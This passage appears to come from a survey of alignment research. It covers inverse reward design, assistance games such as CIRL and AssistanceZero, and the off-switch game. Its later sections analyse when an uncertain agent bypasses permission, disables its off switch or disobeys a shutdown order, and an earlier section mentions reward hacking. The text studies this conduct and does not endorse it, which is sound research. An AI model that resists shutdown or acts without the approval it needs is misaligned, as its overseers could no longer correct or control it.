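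This moves some of the original difficulty back to the designer, who does not have to foresee lava but does have to find a fallback that will be tolerable in places nobody has foreseen. Staying put is sensible in a park but dangerous on a railway crossing. If the charity's agent treated "leave the money where it is" as its reference point, it could miss a loan repayment.

### The Lavaland experiments

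Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inference combined with worst-case planning in grid worlds called Lavaland. The robot had to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava, and compared their method with a robot that optimised the written reward literally.

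In the first of four conditions, the robot could recognise every kind of terrain, including lava, but the designer had never considered lava. In the second, two sensors gave matching readings throughout training, but one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that relied on the wrong sensor would head straight for the lava. This condition modelled *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits a measure that no longer tracks what the designer meant by it. The researchers drew the written rewards at random in both conditions.

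The other two conditions were harder because the robot had no feature that stood for lava. It saw each cell as a list of 50 numbers, drawn from a probability distribution that depended on the hidden terrain type. The designer had in mind rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and could express them in two ways:

- **Raw observations.** The designer collected 1,000 examples of the three known terrains and fitted a weighted sum of the 50 numbers to the intended rewards.
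- **Classifier features.** The designer trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and attached the intended reward to each label.

Robots using inverse reward design touched lava less often than literal ones in the first two conditions, and the raw-observation results were broadly similar. The 2017 paper shows the share of runs that touched lava in a bar chart without printed values, with an axis that goes up to 40% for the first two conditions and 80% for the others. The raw-observation result is more interesting because the robot avoided something for which it had no concept. Many sets of weights on the 50 numbers fitted the designer's reward equally well on dirt, grass and targets but gave very different values to lava. Some of them made lava very bad, so a robot planning for the worst case avoided it.

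All the methods did worse with classifier features. The classifier had to give every lava cell one of three labels, and a single cell labelled "target" was enough to attract a literal robot. If a map had five lava cells and the classifier labelled each a target with probability 0.2, at least one would be labelled a target 67% of the time. Inference was also harder because it fitted weights on the 50 raw numbers to training behaviour that came from planning with the labels, which are not a weighted sum of those numbers. It therefore had to find weights that reproduced the behaviour at all before it could estimate their uncertainty.

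The experiments do not show how much the inference and the pessimism each contributed, because no robot combined the posterior with expected-reward planning. The outcome measure also favours inaction, since a robot that never moved would have a perfect score. The researchers chose their planner after a preliminary comparison that used the first two kinds of feature, which may make the results for those conditions look better than they should. A conference reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper considered the toy problems suitable as a proof of concept, but wanted to see the method on a real task with a reward from a person.

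### Is the pessimism justified?

In the interview, Filan objected that an agent should maximise expected utility, which is the standard view in decision theory. The objection is especially strong here because the true reward is supposed to measure everything the designer cares about, so a weight of −10 already expresses how bad lava would be. An agent that also gives extra attention to bad outcomes seems to count their badness twice.

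Hadfield-Menell replied that risk aversion stands in for knowledge that the model leaves out. He and his colleagues had used a Gaussian prior, the symmetrical bell curve, which he called lazy. A better prior would allow for rare but catastrophic failures. Filan pointed out that adding extreme values symmetrically would not be enough, and Hadfield-Menell agreed that the extra probability would have to go to bad outcomes.

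For example, suppose the weight of lava is −100 with probability 0.05, 0 with probability 0.9 and +10 with probability 0.05. The average is −4.5, so an agent that maximises expected reward expects to lose 2.5 on the shortcut and takes the detour. If the highest possible weight were +100 instead of +10, the average would be zero and the agent would cross the lava.

The reply meets the objection but changes the reason for being careful. The agent should now avoid lava because things that designers forget are more often disastrous than wonderful, which is a belief about the world that somebody has to give the agent. An agent with the lopsided prior would also be less rigid than a worst-case planner. It would cross the lava if the shortcut saved more than 4.5, and it would become bolder as evidence made disaster less likely. A worst-case planner ignores a candidate's probability once that candidate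 is in its sample.

Hadfield-Menell argued for risk aversion partly because it is convenient, since it gives the designer the benefit of a prior that favors caution without having to specify one. He conceded that adjusting priors until the agent behaves as desired is close to adjusting the objective directly. He also suggested that the part of a system that pursues goals will use simplified models of the world, so planning conservatively within those models may produce better results on average in the world itself. He considered it an open question which features of a situation make risk aversion the right policy.

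### Asking the designer

An agent that can ask a question does not have to avoid gold as if it were lava. If the robot could learn the true weight before choosing, it would take the detour when the weight was −10 and the shortcut otherwise, for an average gain of (0 + 2 + 12) / 3, or about 4.7. Without asking, the expected-reward agent gains 2 on average and the worst-case agent gains 0.

However, a strict worst-case agent would not ask the designer about lava if asking reduced its reward at all. In its worst case, the designer says that lava is terrible and the robot takes the detour it would have taken anyway, so asking scores slightly below zero relative to the detour. The reckless expected-reward agent would ask even if doing so reduced its reward by up to about 2.7. A designer who wants an agent that is both careful and inquisitive must therefore give it a separate reason to ask.

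In active inverse reward design, that reason is information. The method of Mindermann and colleagues, which asks the designer to pick the best of a small set of reward functions, chooses the set with the largest expected *information gain*:

gain = H(answer) − average over true rewards of H(answer, given the true reward)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term favours questions whose answer the agent cannot predict. The second removes questions that are unpredictable only because the designer would be guessing. If half the candidates would lead the designer to say yes and the other half to say no, the answer provides one bit of information. If the designer would toss a coin under every candidate, the answer is just as hard to predict but provides no information.

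The agent can also fix most of the weights and let the designer set the rest. Mindermann and colleagues imagine a screen with sliders, on which the designer moves one or two weights and watches the behaviour change. In each experiment, they asked a simulated designer 20 questions and tested the agent in 100 new environments. In one task the agent chose among 100 flights with 20 features each, and in the other it moved around a grid among 20 "hot" and "cold" objects. They measured *regret*, the reward lost compared with an agent that knows the true reward. Questions chosen for information gain gave much lower regret than random ones or full inverse reward design, and often recovered the true reward completely.

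The agent was not cautious in these tests, because it always planned with the average of its posterior. The questions would not have helped with lava either, because they were all about behaviour in the original training environment. The simulated designer also made mistakes in exactly the way and at the rate that the agent assumed.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addresses both gaps. The agent records the environments it encounters in deployment, groups them into batches and asks about behaviour in each. A risk-averse planner is supposed to keep it safe until it has the answers. In Liampas's tests on a 12 × 12 grid, active inverse reward design with a single environment came close to the best possible performance after about 50 answers but never fully identified the true reward. The batch method identified it after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size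 and number of batches. The variety of environments seems to account for the difference, since configurations with more or larger batches learned at least twice as fast as the basic one.

Another test had six batches with ten answers each, and each new batch contained features absent from all the earlier ones. The agent reached the best performance after about 40 answers, before the last new features had appeared. It was choosing from a fixed list of candidate rewards that already included weights for those features, so earlier answers had probably also narrowed down the weights for later features. An agent in the real world would have no candidate weights for features nobody had thought of.

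Liampas compared worst-case planning on samples of 10 and 100 rewards with a planner that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average reward. Subtracting the variance once did best, and subtracting 100 times the variance made the agent too cautious. Early on, when the agent was very unsure, risk-averse planning roughly halved the variance of the reward in the test with new features. But the cautious routes generally earned much less at that stage. They caught up only when the agent was almost sure of the true reward, and by then a planner without caution did just as well.

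Penalising variance can make a planner reject an option that is good under every candidate reward. Suppose an unfamiliar cell is worth either 5 or 15, with equal probability, and crossing it saves 2. The total is 7 or 17, with an average of 12 and a variance of 25, so a planner that subtracts the variance from the average scores the cell at −13. It would prefer a certain loss of 10 to crossing. A worst-case planner would score the cell at 7 and cross it. Liampas describes an extreme form of this problem, in which an agent takes a harmful action because its reward is certain, and a milder form called *blindness to success*, in which the agent stays in safe states and neglects its goal.

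Asking also takes people's time. In the batch method, the designer must answer each question separately for every environment in the batch. When Liampas tried using one answer for the whole batch, the agent's beliefs never settled on a single reward, since a reward function that does best in one environment may do worst in another. The answers were also simulated, and Liampas expects people to find it hard to judge a reward function by its weights.

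Later work studies how an agent should choose such requests. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also uses information gain, both to find the states most worth asking about and to choose the form of feedback. It accounts for the burden each form places on the person and the chance that the person will not respond. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues work on inferring rewards that carry over to new settings. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), an agent that may be unable to undo its mistakes asks a mentor for help and tries to follow the mentor's policy.

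## Assistance games: serving a person whose goal is hidden

An agent that uses inverse reward design receives one message from its designer, the written reward, and needs a separate reason to ask for more. In an *assistance game*, the person and the agent both keep acting. The agent asks or waits whenever that is the best way to earn the reward it shares with the person, so the designer doesn't have to add curiosity or pessimism separately.

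### How the game works

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the basic form of an assistance game, with one person and one agent. Researchers call this form CIRL, after the paper's title.

| Part | Symbol | In the charity example |
|---|---|---|
| States of the world | S | Account balances, contracts, who controls what |
| The person's actions | Aᴴ | Answering an email, moving money, turning down an offer |
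| The agent's actions | Aᴿ | Buying index funds, sending a question, taking over a supplier |
| Transition probabilities | T | How likely each next state is, given both actions |
| Reward parameters | θ | The weights on growth and takeovers |
| Shared reward | R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | How good each step is by the treasurer's standards |
| Prior | P₀ | How likely each starting state and each θ is |
| Discount factor | γ | How much less later rewards count |

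At the start, chance draws a state and a value of θ from the prior. The person sees θ and the agent does not. At every step both see the current state and choose an action, and both earn the same reward. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ)

The person and the agent share a reward, so both gain when the person teaches and the agent learns. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning leaves this out because it assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A good teacher would also show the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

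Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes three principles for beneficial machines, and each corresponds to part of the game. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which the shared reward represents. The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are, so θ is hidden and the agent starts with a prior over it. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour, which it observes through the person's actions.

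The preferences in θ include ones the person has never mentioned or thought about, such as the treasurer's dislike of takeovers. In the formal game, the person observes θ exactly, which amounts to assuming that the treasurer would answer correctly if asked about takeovers.

### What the agent has to remember

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the agent's posterior over θ, so the agent doesn't need to keep a record of everything that has happened. Future rewards depend on the current state, what both players do next, and θ. The agent can see the state, so the past is useful to it only as evidence about θ, and the posterior already includes that evidence.

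After the person takes action aᴴ in state s, the agent updates its beliefs b by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ)

The last term is the probability that a person with preferences θ would act that way. The charity's agent made this kind of update when it read about the warehouse offer and went from even odds to 0.8. Once it had stored the 0.8, it could have deleted the email, but only if its model of the treasurer was right. If it later learned that the treasurer had turned down the warehouse for lack of time, it would need the email again.

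This result lets researchers turn the game into a problem for a single decision-maker. If the person's policy is fixed, the person is part of the agent's environment, and θ is a part of the state that the agent can't see. The result is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, for which planning methods already exist. Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020) showed this equivalence in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*.

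If the person's policy is not fixed, the person's and the agent's policies have to be planned together. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the single-agent version of this problem. At each step, an imaginary coordinator chooses an action for the agent and a rule for what the person does under each possible θ. The coordinator then sees what the person did and updates the posterior. With ten possible values of θ and five actions, there are 5¹⁰ rules to consider at each step, or nearly ten million.

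Even so, this is much easier than the general problem of two cooperating players who each have private information, because here θ is the only private information. But the coordinator is a mathematical convenience, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan.

### Inverse reward design as a game of two turns

Inverse reward design is an assistance game with two turns. In the first, the person writes a proxy reward. In the second, the agent acts in a new environment without further contact with the person and earns the true reward. The hidden θ is the vector of true weights w, and the person's policy gives the probability that a designer with those weights writes each proxy. The agent's posterior over θ after the first turn is therefore the posterior of inverse reward design.

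Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a closely related game, in which the person gives demonstrations and the agent then acts alone. They prove that the agent's best policy, once it is alone, is to maximise reward under the average θ, the same averaging that led the robot to cross the lava. An agent playing the two-turn game optimally is thus no more careful than any other agent that maximises expected reward. The pessimism in the Lavaland experiments was an addition to the game.

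The game changes what the person should do in the first turn. In one of the paper's examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that the person preferred staples, but not how slightly, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that the two items have similar value and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. In the best joint solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

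By the same reasoning, a designer who knew that the robot would interpret the written reward might choose a more informative one, even if it produced slightly worse behaviour in training. Inverse reward design does not account for this, because it assumes that the designer cares only about how the robot behaves in training.

### When asking is worth more than acting

With more than two turns, the agent can learn something before it commits to a choice. The *value of information* is the expected reward of choosing with the information, minus the expected reward of the best choice without it. An agent that maximises expected reward will seek the information if this value exceeds the reward it loses by getting it.

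Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. The right one is worth 10 and the wrong one −10, and asking the person which is right reduces the total by 1.

| Confidence in the likelier action | Act now | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 9 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 |
| 95% | 9 | 9 |
| 98% | 9.6 | 9 |

At even odds, acting has an expected reward of 0 and asking guarantees 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent asks. At 98% confidence, acting has an expected reward of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 10 = 9.6, so it acts. The agent switches from asking to acting at 95%. It asks because the answer might improve its choice, not because it is averse to risk. A strict worst-case planner would still ask at 98%, because asking guarantees 9 and acting could lose 10.

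The agent also becomes more careful as the stakes rise. If the wrong action were worth −1,000, acting at 98% confidence would have an expected reward of −10.2, and the agent would keep asking until it was about 99.9% sure. But it has to know that the stakes are high. If it has never considered that taking over a supplier might be a disaster, it sees little to gain from asking.

The value of an answer also depends on how reliable the person is. If the person answers correctly 90% of the time, asking at even odds is worth 9 − 1 − 1 = 7. An agent that is already 90% confident gains nothing from this person's answer, because an answer against its guess would only bring it back to even odds. Since asking also lowers the payoff, the agent would act without asking.

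Like a penalty on takeovers, this kind of caution doesn't rule out any action completely. If the charity's agent were 98% sure that the treasurer would welcome a takeover, it might go ahead without asking. For the agent to consult the treasurer no matter how sure it was, its candidate rewards would need to include some that penalise acting without permission, as well as some that penalise takeovers. The off-switch game applies the same reasoning to an agent that can let a person shut it down.

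### Helping before the goal is clear

On the podcast TalkRL, Shah contrasted two ways to build a helpful system. In *reward learning*, one module infers what people want and another pursues it. In *assistance*, a single policy does both. Shah said the distinction is about what the finished system does, and that developers could train either kind with human feedback.

The 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues derives several behaviours that become possible when one policy does both jobs. One is that the agent asks only about what matters to its next decisions. A separate learning module might try to learn all the treasurer's preferences, including those about every kind of supplier. But if the agent has no way of taking over a supplier, the answer cannot change its plan, so it has no reason to ask. This saves the treasurer's time, but the agent may not ask about a limit until it is able to cross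 it.

The agent can also plan around feedback it has not yet received. Suppose the treasurer is travelling until Friday, and the agent doesn't know whether the charity will need the money this year. It can compare fees and prepare the paperwork for several accounts, which will be useful whatever the treasurer says. It should put off buying a five-year bond, because that would tie up the money before the treasurer can answer. The agent has this reason to delay an irreversible step only if it expects to learn more from the treasurer.

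Finally, the agent can learn from ordinary actions that nobody intended as feedback. If the treasurer moves $5,000 from the reserve fund to the current account, the agent can infer that the charity needs cash at short notice. It can even leave a decision open to see what the treasurer does.

### A larger game: building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had tried these ideas only in very small games, usually with ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together in the block-building video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Only the person can see what the finished house should look like. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either of them adds 1 to the score, and each incorrect one subtracts 1.

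Laidlaw and colleagues first trained assistants with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method of learning by trial and error. They tested these assistants on houses that had not appeared in training, alongside a simulated person, which was a neural network trained to imitate human players.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
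| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Standard PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The standard PPO assistant built almost nothing. Early in training, most of its guesses about where to put blocks were wrong and lost reward, so it learned to leave the blocks alone. It had failed to learn what the person wanted, though its inaction might look like caution.

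AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AssistanceZero's network also predicts which block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next. The search uses these predictions to estimate the reward of each possible action.

The choice of simulated person mattered too. Simulated people that only maximised reward built much faster than real players and predicted those players' actions poorly. Networks that only imitated players predicted them well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. Laidlaw and colleagues settled on a simulated person that combined imitation with planning. With it, the new assistant cut the person's building actions from 245 to 179 and built 26% of the house, compared with about 3% for an assistant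 trained to imitate an expert human helper.

Real players then tried the assistants. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. On a five-point scale, participants rated the helpfulness of the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, when a player broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it removed the others.

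This is good evidence that an assistant can handle an enormous number of possible goals. It is weaker evidence about unstated limits, because the person could see every block of the goal and had no preferences beyond it. The assistant could only move and place or break blocks, so it could not gain power over anyone except by getting in the person's way.

To make the baseline PPO assistants more active, the researchers tried rewarding them only for their own actions. *AssistanceZero* warns that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from acting so that it could do the work itself. A shared reward removes that incentive because the person's correct blocks count as much as the assistant's.

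The paper also sketches a version for language models, in which chat messages are the actions and a second model judges whether the user's task is complete. Such an assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, which the Minecraft assistant could not do.

### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

AssistanceZero works well in practice but has no guarantee. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides one for a simpler game that a person and an assistant play repeatedly. In each round, the person sees their current preference and acts. The assistant sees only this action before responding, and both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant sees the reward after every round, unlike the agent in the usual analysis of CIRL.

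As they play, the person must learn to choose actions that are both useful in themselves and informative to the assistant, and the assistant must learn to interpret them. If the person has ten possible preferences and each player has five actions, there are 5¹⁵ possible pairs of policies, or about 30 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the problem has diminishing returns, a structure that lets efficient algorithms avoid searching through every pair. In their solution, the person rarely changes policy, so that the assistant has time to adapt.

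Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The total shortfall from this level grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so making the average shortfall ten times smaller takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the person and assistant agree on a code in advance, the same reduction takes about 100 times as many rounds. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are equal, which most specialists believe is false.

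The guarantee concerns average reward and gives little protection against rare catastrophes, because one disastrous round can lower the total by at most 1. It also assumes that the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on learning if preferences can respond to earlier rounds. Only what the players learn carries over from one round to the next. The assistant always has the same set of actions, so it cannot build up resources or power.

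### Understanding a person in one round

In some games, the person can make the goal clear with a single action. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a robot that helps a person stack blocks into one of two shapes, A or B. At a certain point, a person who wants A has to put the next block at the side, but a person who wants B can put it at the side or on top.

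Suppose the robot initially gives A a probability of 0.25, and the person puts a block at the side. A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that someone who wants B would do this half the time. Its probability for A rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.375) = 0.4, so it still builds B. Putting the block on top would have confirmed B. The person therefore cannot get A, whatever they do, if the robot's initial probability for A is below one third.

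The robot does better if it assumes the person is choosing actions for it to interpret. Someone who wanted B would then put the block on top, because that would make the goal clear. A block at the side therefore means A, much as "some of the apples" suggests "not all of them". Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a class of games in which each goal can have its own distinguishing action, one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution to the game. Their method also avoids the slow planning that POMDPs normally require.

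Earlier researchers objected that such a robot might be more sensitive to wrong assumptions about the person. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot responds more readily to what people do, which gives people more control even if the assumptions are wrong. Still, a person who wanted B but casually put the block at the side would get the wrong shape.

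## When an uncertain agent asks permission or accepts shutdown

An agent can ask a question and still ignore the answer. Accepting shutdown is a harder test of deference, because an agent earns no further reward after it is switched off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so an agent with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody built in a wish to survive. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether an agent unsure of its objective would still have that reason.

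### Act, switch off or wait

Their game is an assistance game with one decision for the agent and at most one for the person. The agent is considering an action whose value to the person is U. The person knows U, but the agent has only a probability distribution over it. Switching off is worth 0.

| Agent's move | Result if the person would allow the action | Result if the person would refuse |
|---|---|---|
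| Act without permission | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person's decision | U | 0 |

A rational person allows the action when U is positive and refuses when it is negative. Waiting therefore earns whichever is larger, U or 0. Since the larger of the two is never less than U and never less than 0, the same holds on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left-hand side is the value of waiting, and the right-hand side is the value of the agent's best choice without the person. So if the person is rational and waiting itself loses no value, waiting is never worse than choosing without them. It is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

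Suppose the charity's agent wants to buy extra servers. It thinks the purchase is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, since the treasurer might strongly object to the charity going into debt for computers. Buying the servers is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Waiting for the treasurer's decision is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the treasurer would block the purchase in exactly the cases where it would do harm.

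The agent benefits from waiting only because the treasurer's decision depends on U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a robot that lightning might disable. If a random event like lightning blocked half of all purchases, good and bad alike, waiting would be worth only 2, and the agent would do better to protect itself from the event.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the treasurer gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the purchase is good or bad. Waiting is worth

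8 × (1 − e) − 4 × e = 8 − 12e

Acting is still worth 4, so the agent waits only if e is below one third. As the agent becomes more confident, a smaller error rate is enough to make it act alone.

| Probability that the purchase is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the treasurer never errs | Error rate above which the agent acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
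| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |

An agent that is certain the purchase is good will not wait for permission if there is any chance that the human will mistakenly refuse. An agent that has learned all it can about its goal may become this certain.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any belief about U and to different error rates for good and bad actions. If the treasurer wrongly refuses good purchases at rate r and wrongly approves bad ones at rate f, waiting is worth 8(1 − r) − 4f. A treasurer who approves everything has r = 0 and f = 1, which makes waiting worth 4, the same as acting. Wrongful approvals can thus cancel the benefit of asking, but only wrongful refusals can make waiting worse than acting, so when this agent bypasses the treasurer, it does so because it expects the treasurer to refuse a good purchase.

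People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model with this property. In a moderately noisy version of it, the treasurer would approve the good purchase 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time. Waiting would be worth about 5.4, so the agent would still wait. If the agent's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the agent's best choice alone is

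σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here C is the probability that the person overrules the agent's best guess, and S is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with U. The term |μ| × C is what the agent would lose if the overruling were unrelated to U. The other term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the car has little doubt about its goal and the child has poor judgement.

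*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small chance of a misleading answer can be enough to stop an assistant from deferring to its user. In its example, an assistant is deciding whether to book its user an expensive hotel. It thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and deferring is worth 40.5 if the user's answer is always accurate. If the answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better to book without asking. Users might mislead the assistant because they are lying, mistaken about what they want or hard to hear.

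Deferring to the user also differs from learning what the user wants. In the hotel example, with an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7. Hearing the answer while remaining free to ignore it is worth 40, because the assistant would book even if the user said no. An agent can therefore value information about a person's wishes and still have no reason to obey a refusal.

Neth accepts that an agent with a reasonable prior may be right to overrule a person who is probably mistaken, but points out that the assistance game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify people's preferences correctly. If deference depends on the prior, designers have to get the prior right instead. Neth also notes that agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes may avoid even free information, because it could mislead them. This is awkward for designers who want agents to plan for the worst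 case and also defer to people.

Designers cannot solve the problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a designer who builds a robot for an unknown customer. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it wait more readily but reduced its value to the customer, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. In Filan's 2021 interview, Hadfield-Menell said that the inference methods of the time could not track uncertainty about goals well enough for systems capable of posing an extreme threat. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) takes a step towards realistic uncertainty by using machine-learning models to learn a person's utilities from their preferences, and it recovers the original results.

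In the original game, the agent also learns about U only from the person's decision. If the treasurer errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 6.8. An agent that could find out on its own whether the purchase was good, for example by reading the charity's rules on debt, could earn 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent might disable its off switch, investigate and then decide.

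### Repeated rounds and costly questions

In the original game, nothing happens after the person's decision. Suppose instead that the agent works for 100 months, can stay idle in any of them, and shuts down only if it chooses to obey. It proposes the servers, and the treasurer tells it to shut down. The agent concludes that the servers are a bad idea. But it was also going to suggest an accounting package, which it thinks is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 a month. It disobeys, because obeying would earn nothing more, while staying idle until next month and then proposing the package gives it an even chance of earning 99, or 49.5 on average.

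One fix is to give the treasurer a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the agent running. A rational treasurer would say "wait" if any later proposal could be worthwhile and would order a shutdown only if none could. The agent could then infer from a shutdown order that it had nothing to gain by staying on.

This repair requires the treasurer to judge everything the agent might propose later, as well as the servers. It is also sensitive to mistakes. Staying idle carries no penalty in this game, so even a small chance that the order was wrong gives the agent a reason to stay on. The failure is fairly mild, since the agent waits for another chance and does not buy the rejected servers, but an agent that ignores a shutdown order is still outside the treasurer's control.

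Mistakes become more likely when the agent proposes long plans with many branches, because people find these hard to assess. The treasurer could instead approve only plans in which the agent asks again before each simple step. Each answer would then be more reliable, but giving many more answers takes time.

An agent that is 80% sure about the servers will accept a loss of up to 4 to ask once, but the losses from repeated questions add up. If the purchase takes 100 steps and each question loses 0.1, asking at every step would lose 10, more than the 8 that a perfect answer was worth. A household robot that asked before touching each cup would be useless too. A designer therefore has to let the agent take some actions without permission, and it is hard to make sure that the agent still asks about the important ones.

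### When the agent knows things the person does not

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but still assume that the person is rational, the game lasts one round and the agent can ask without penalty. They prove that if the agent's observations add nothing to the person's, there is an optimal solution in which the agent always waits for the person's decision. They also prove that if the person's observations add nothing to the agent's, there is an optimal solution in which the agent never waits.

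When the agent and the person each know something the other does not, the agent may sometimes need to act without asking the person. In one example, an agent has written code to delete some files. Only the person knows which of two operating system versions the computer runs, and only the agent knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a value of 0.

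| System version | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from the question. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so the person refuses on 1.0 and allows it on 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair do better if the agent runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. The person then knows that any question concerns modern code, and still refuses on 1.0 and allows it on 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

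Giving the person more information can make the agent ask less. Garber and colleagues prove this using a variant with three equally likely system versions and two equally likely types of code.

| System version | Running type A | Running type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version, the pair does best when the agent asks about both types and the person allows the code only on 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the person can see the full version number, the agent should run type A immediately and ask only about type B. The person can then block the one combination that loses 5, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. The agent asks less because, when it never asks about type A, the person can infer that any question is about type B.

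Garber and colleagues also prove that an agent may defer less when it knows less, or when it can send the person more messages. In one of their examples, the optimal agent goes from always waiting to almost never waiting when it can send a single additional message. But if the agent can communicate everything it has observed, there is an optimal solution in which it always waits.

Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the person may harm them even though it earns them the highest possible payoff in all these games, because a payoff function may leave out some of what people want. The file-deletion table, for instance, has no entry for a person who objects to anyone running code on their computer without permission. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise outside their examples.

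An agent may also fail to ask because it expects the person to approve something harmful. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, but the operator cannot see this. She values the grab at +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not, and she puts the probability of danger at 0.3. She therefore expects the grab to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve it. Since asking carries a penalty of 100 and would not change the outcome, the robot goes ahead without asking and is likely to bring down the stack.

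If the robot and the operator both understood that the robot asks only when it has seen a hazard, she would infer from the question that the shelf was unsafe and refuse. Tong shows that the operator can also learn of the hazard over repeated rounds, either from the accidents or from a robot that keeps asking when it sees danger. The example depends partly on the fact that the robot can act or ask but cannot drop its own proposal. An agent in the original off-switch game could switch itself off, which might prevent the accident.

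### When the agent controls what the person sees

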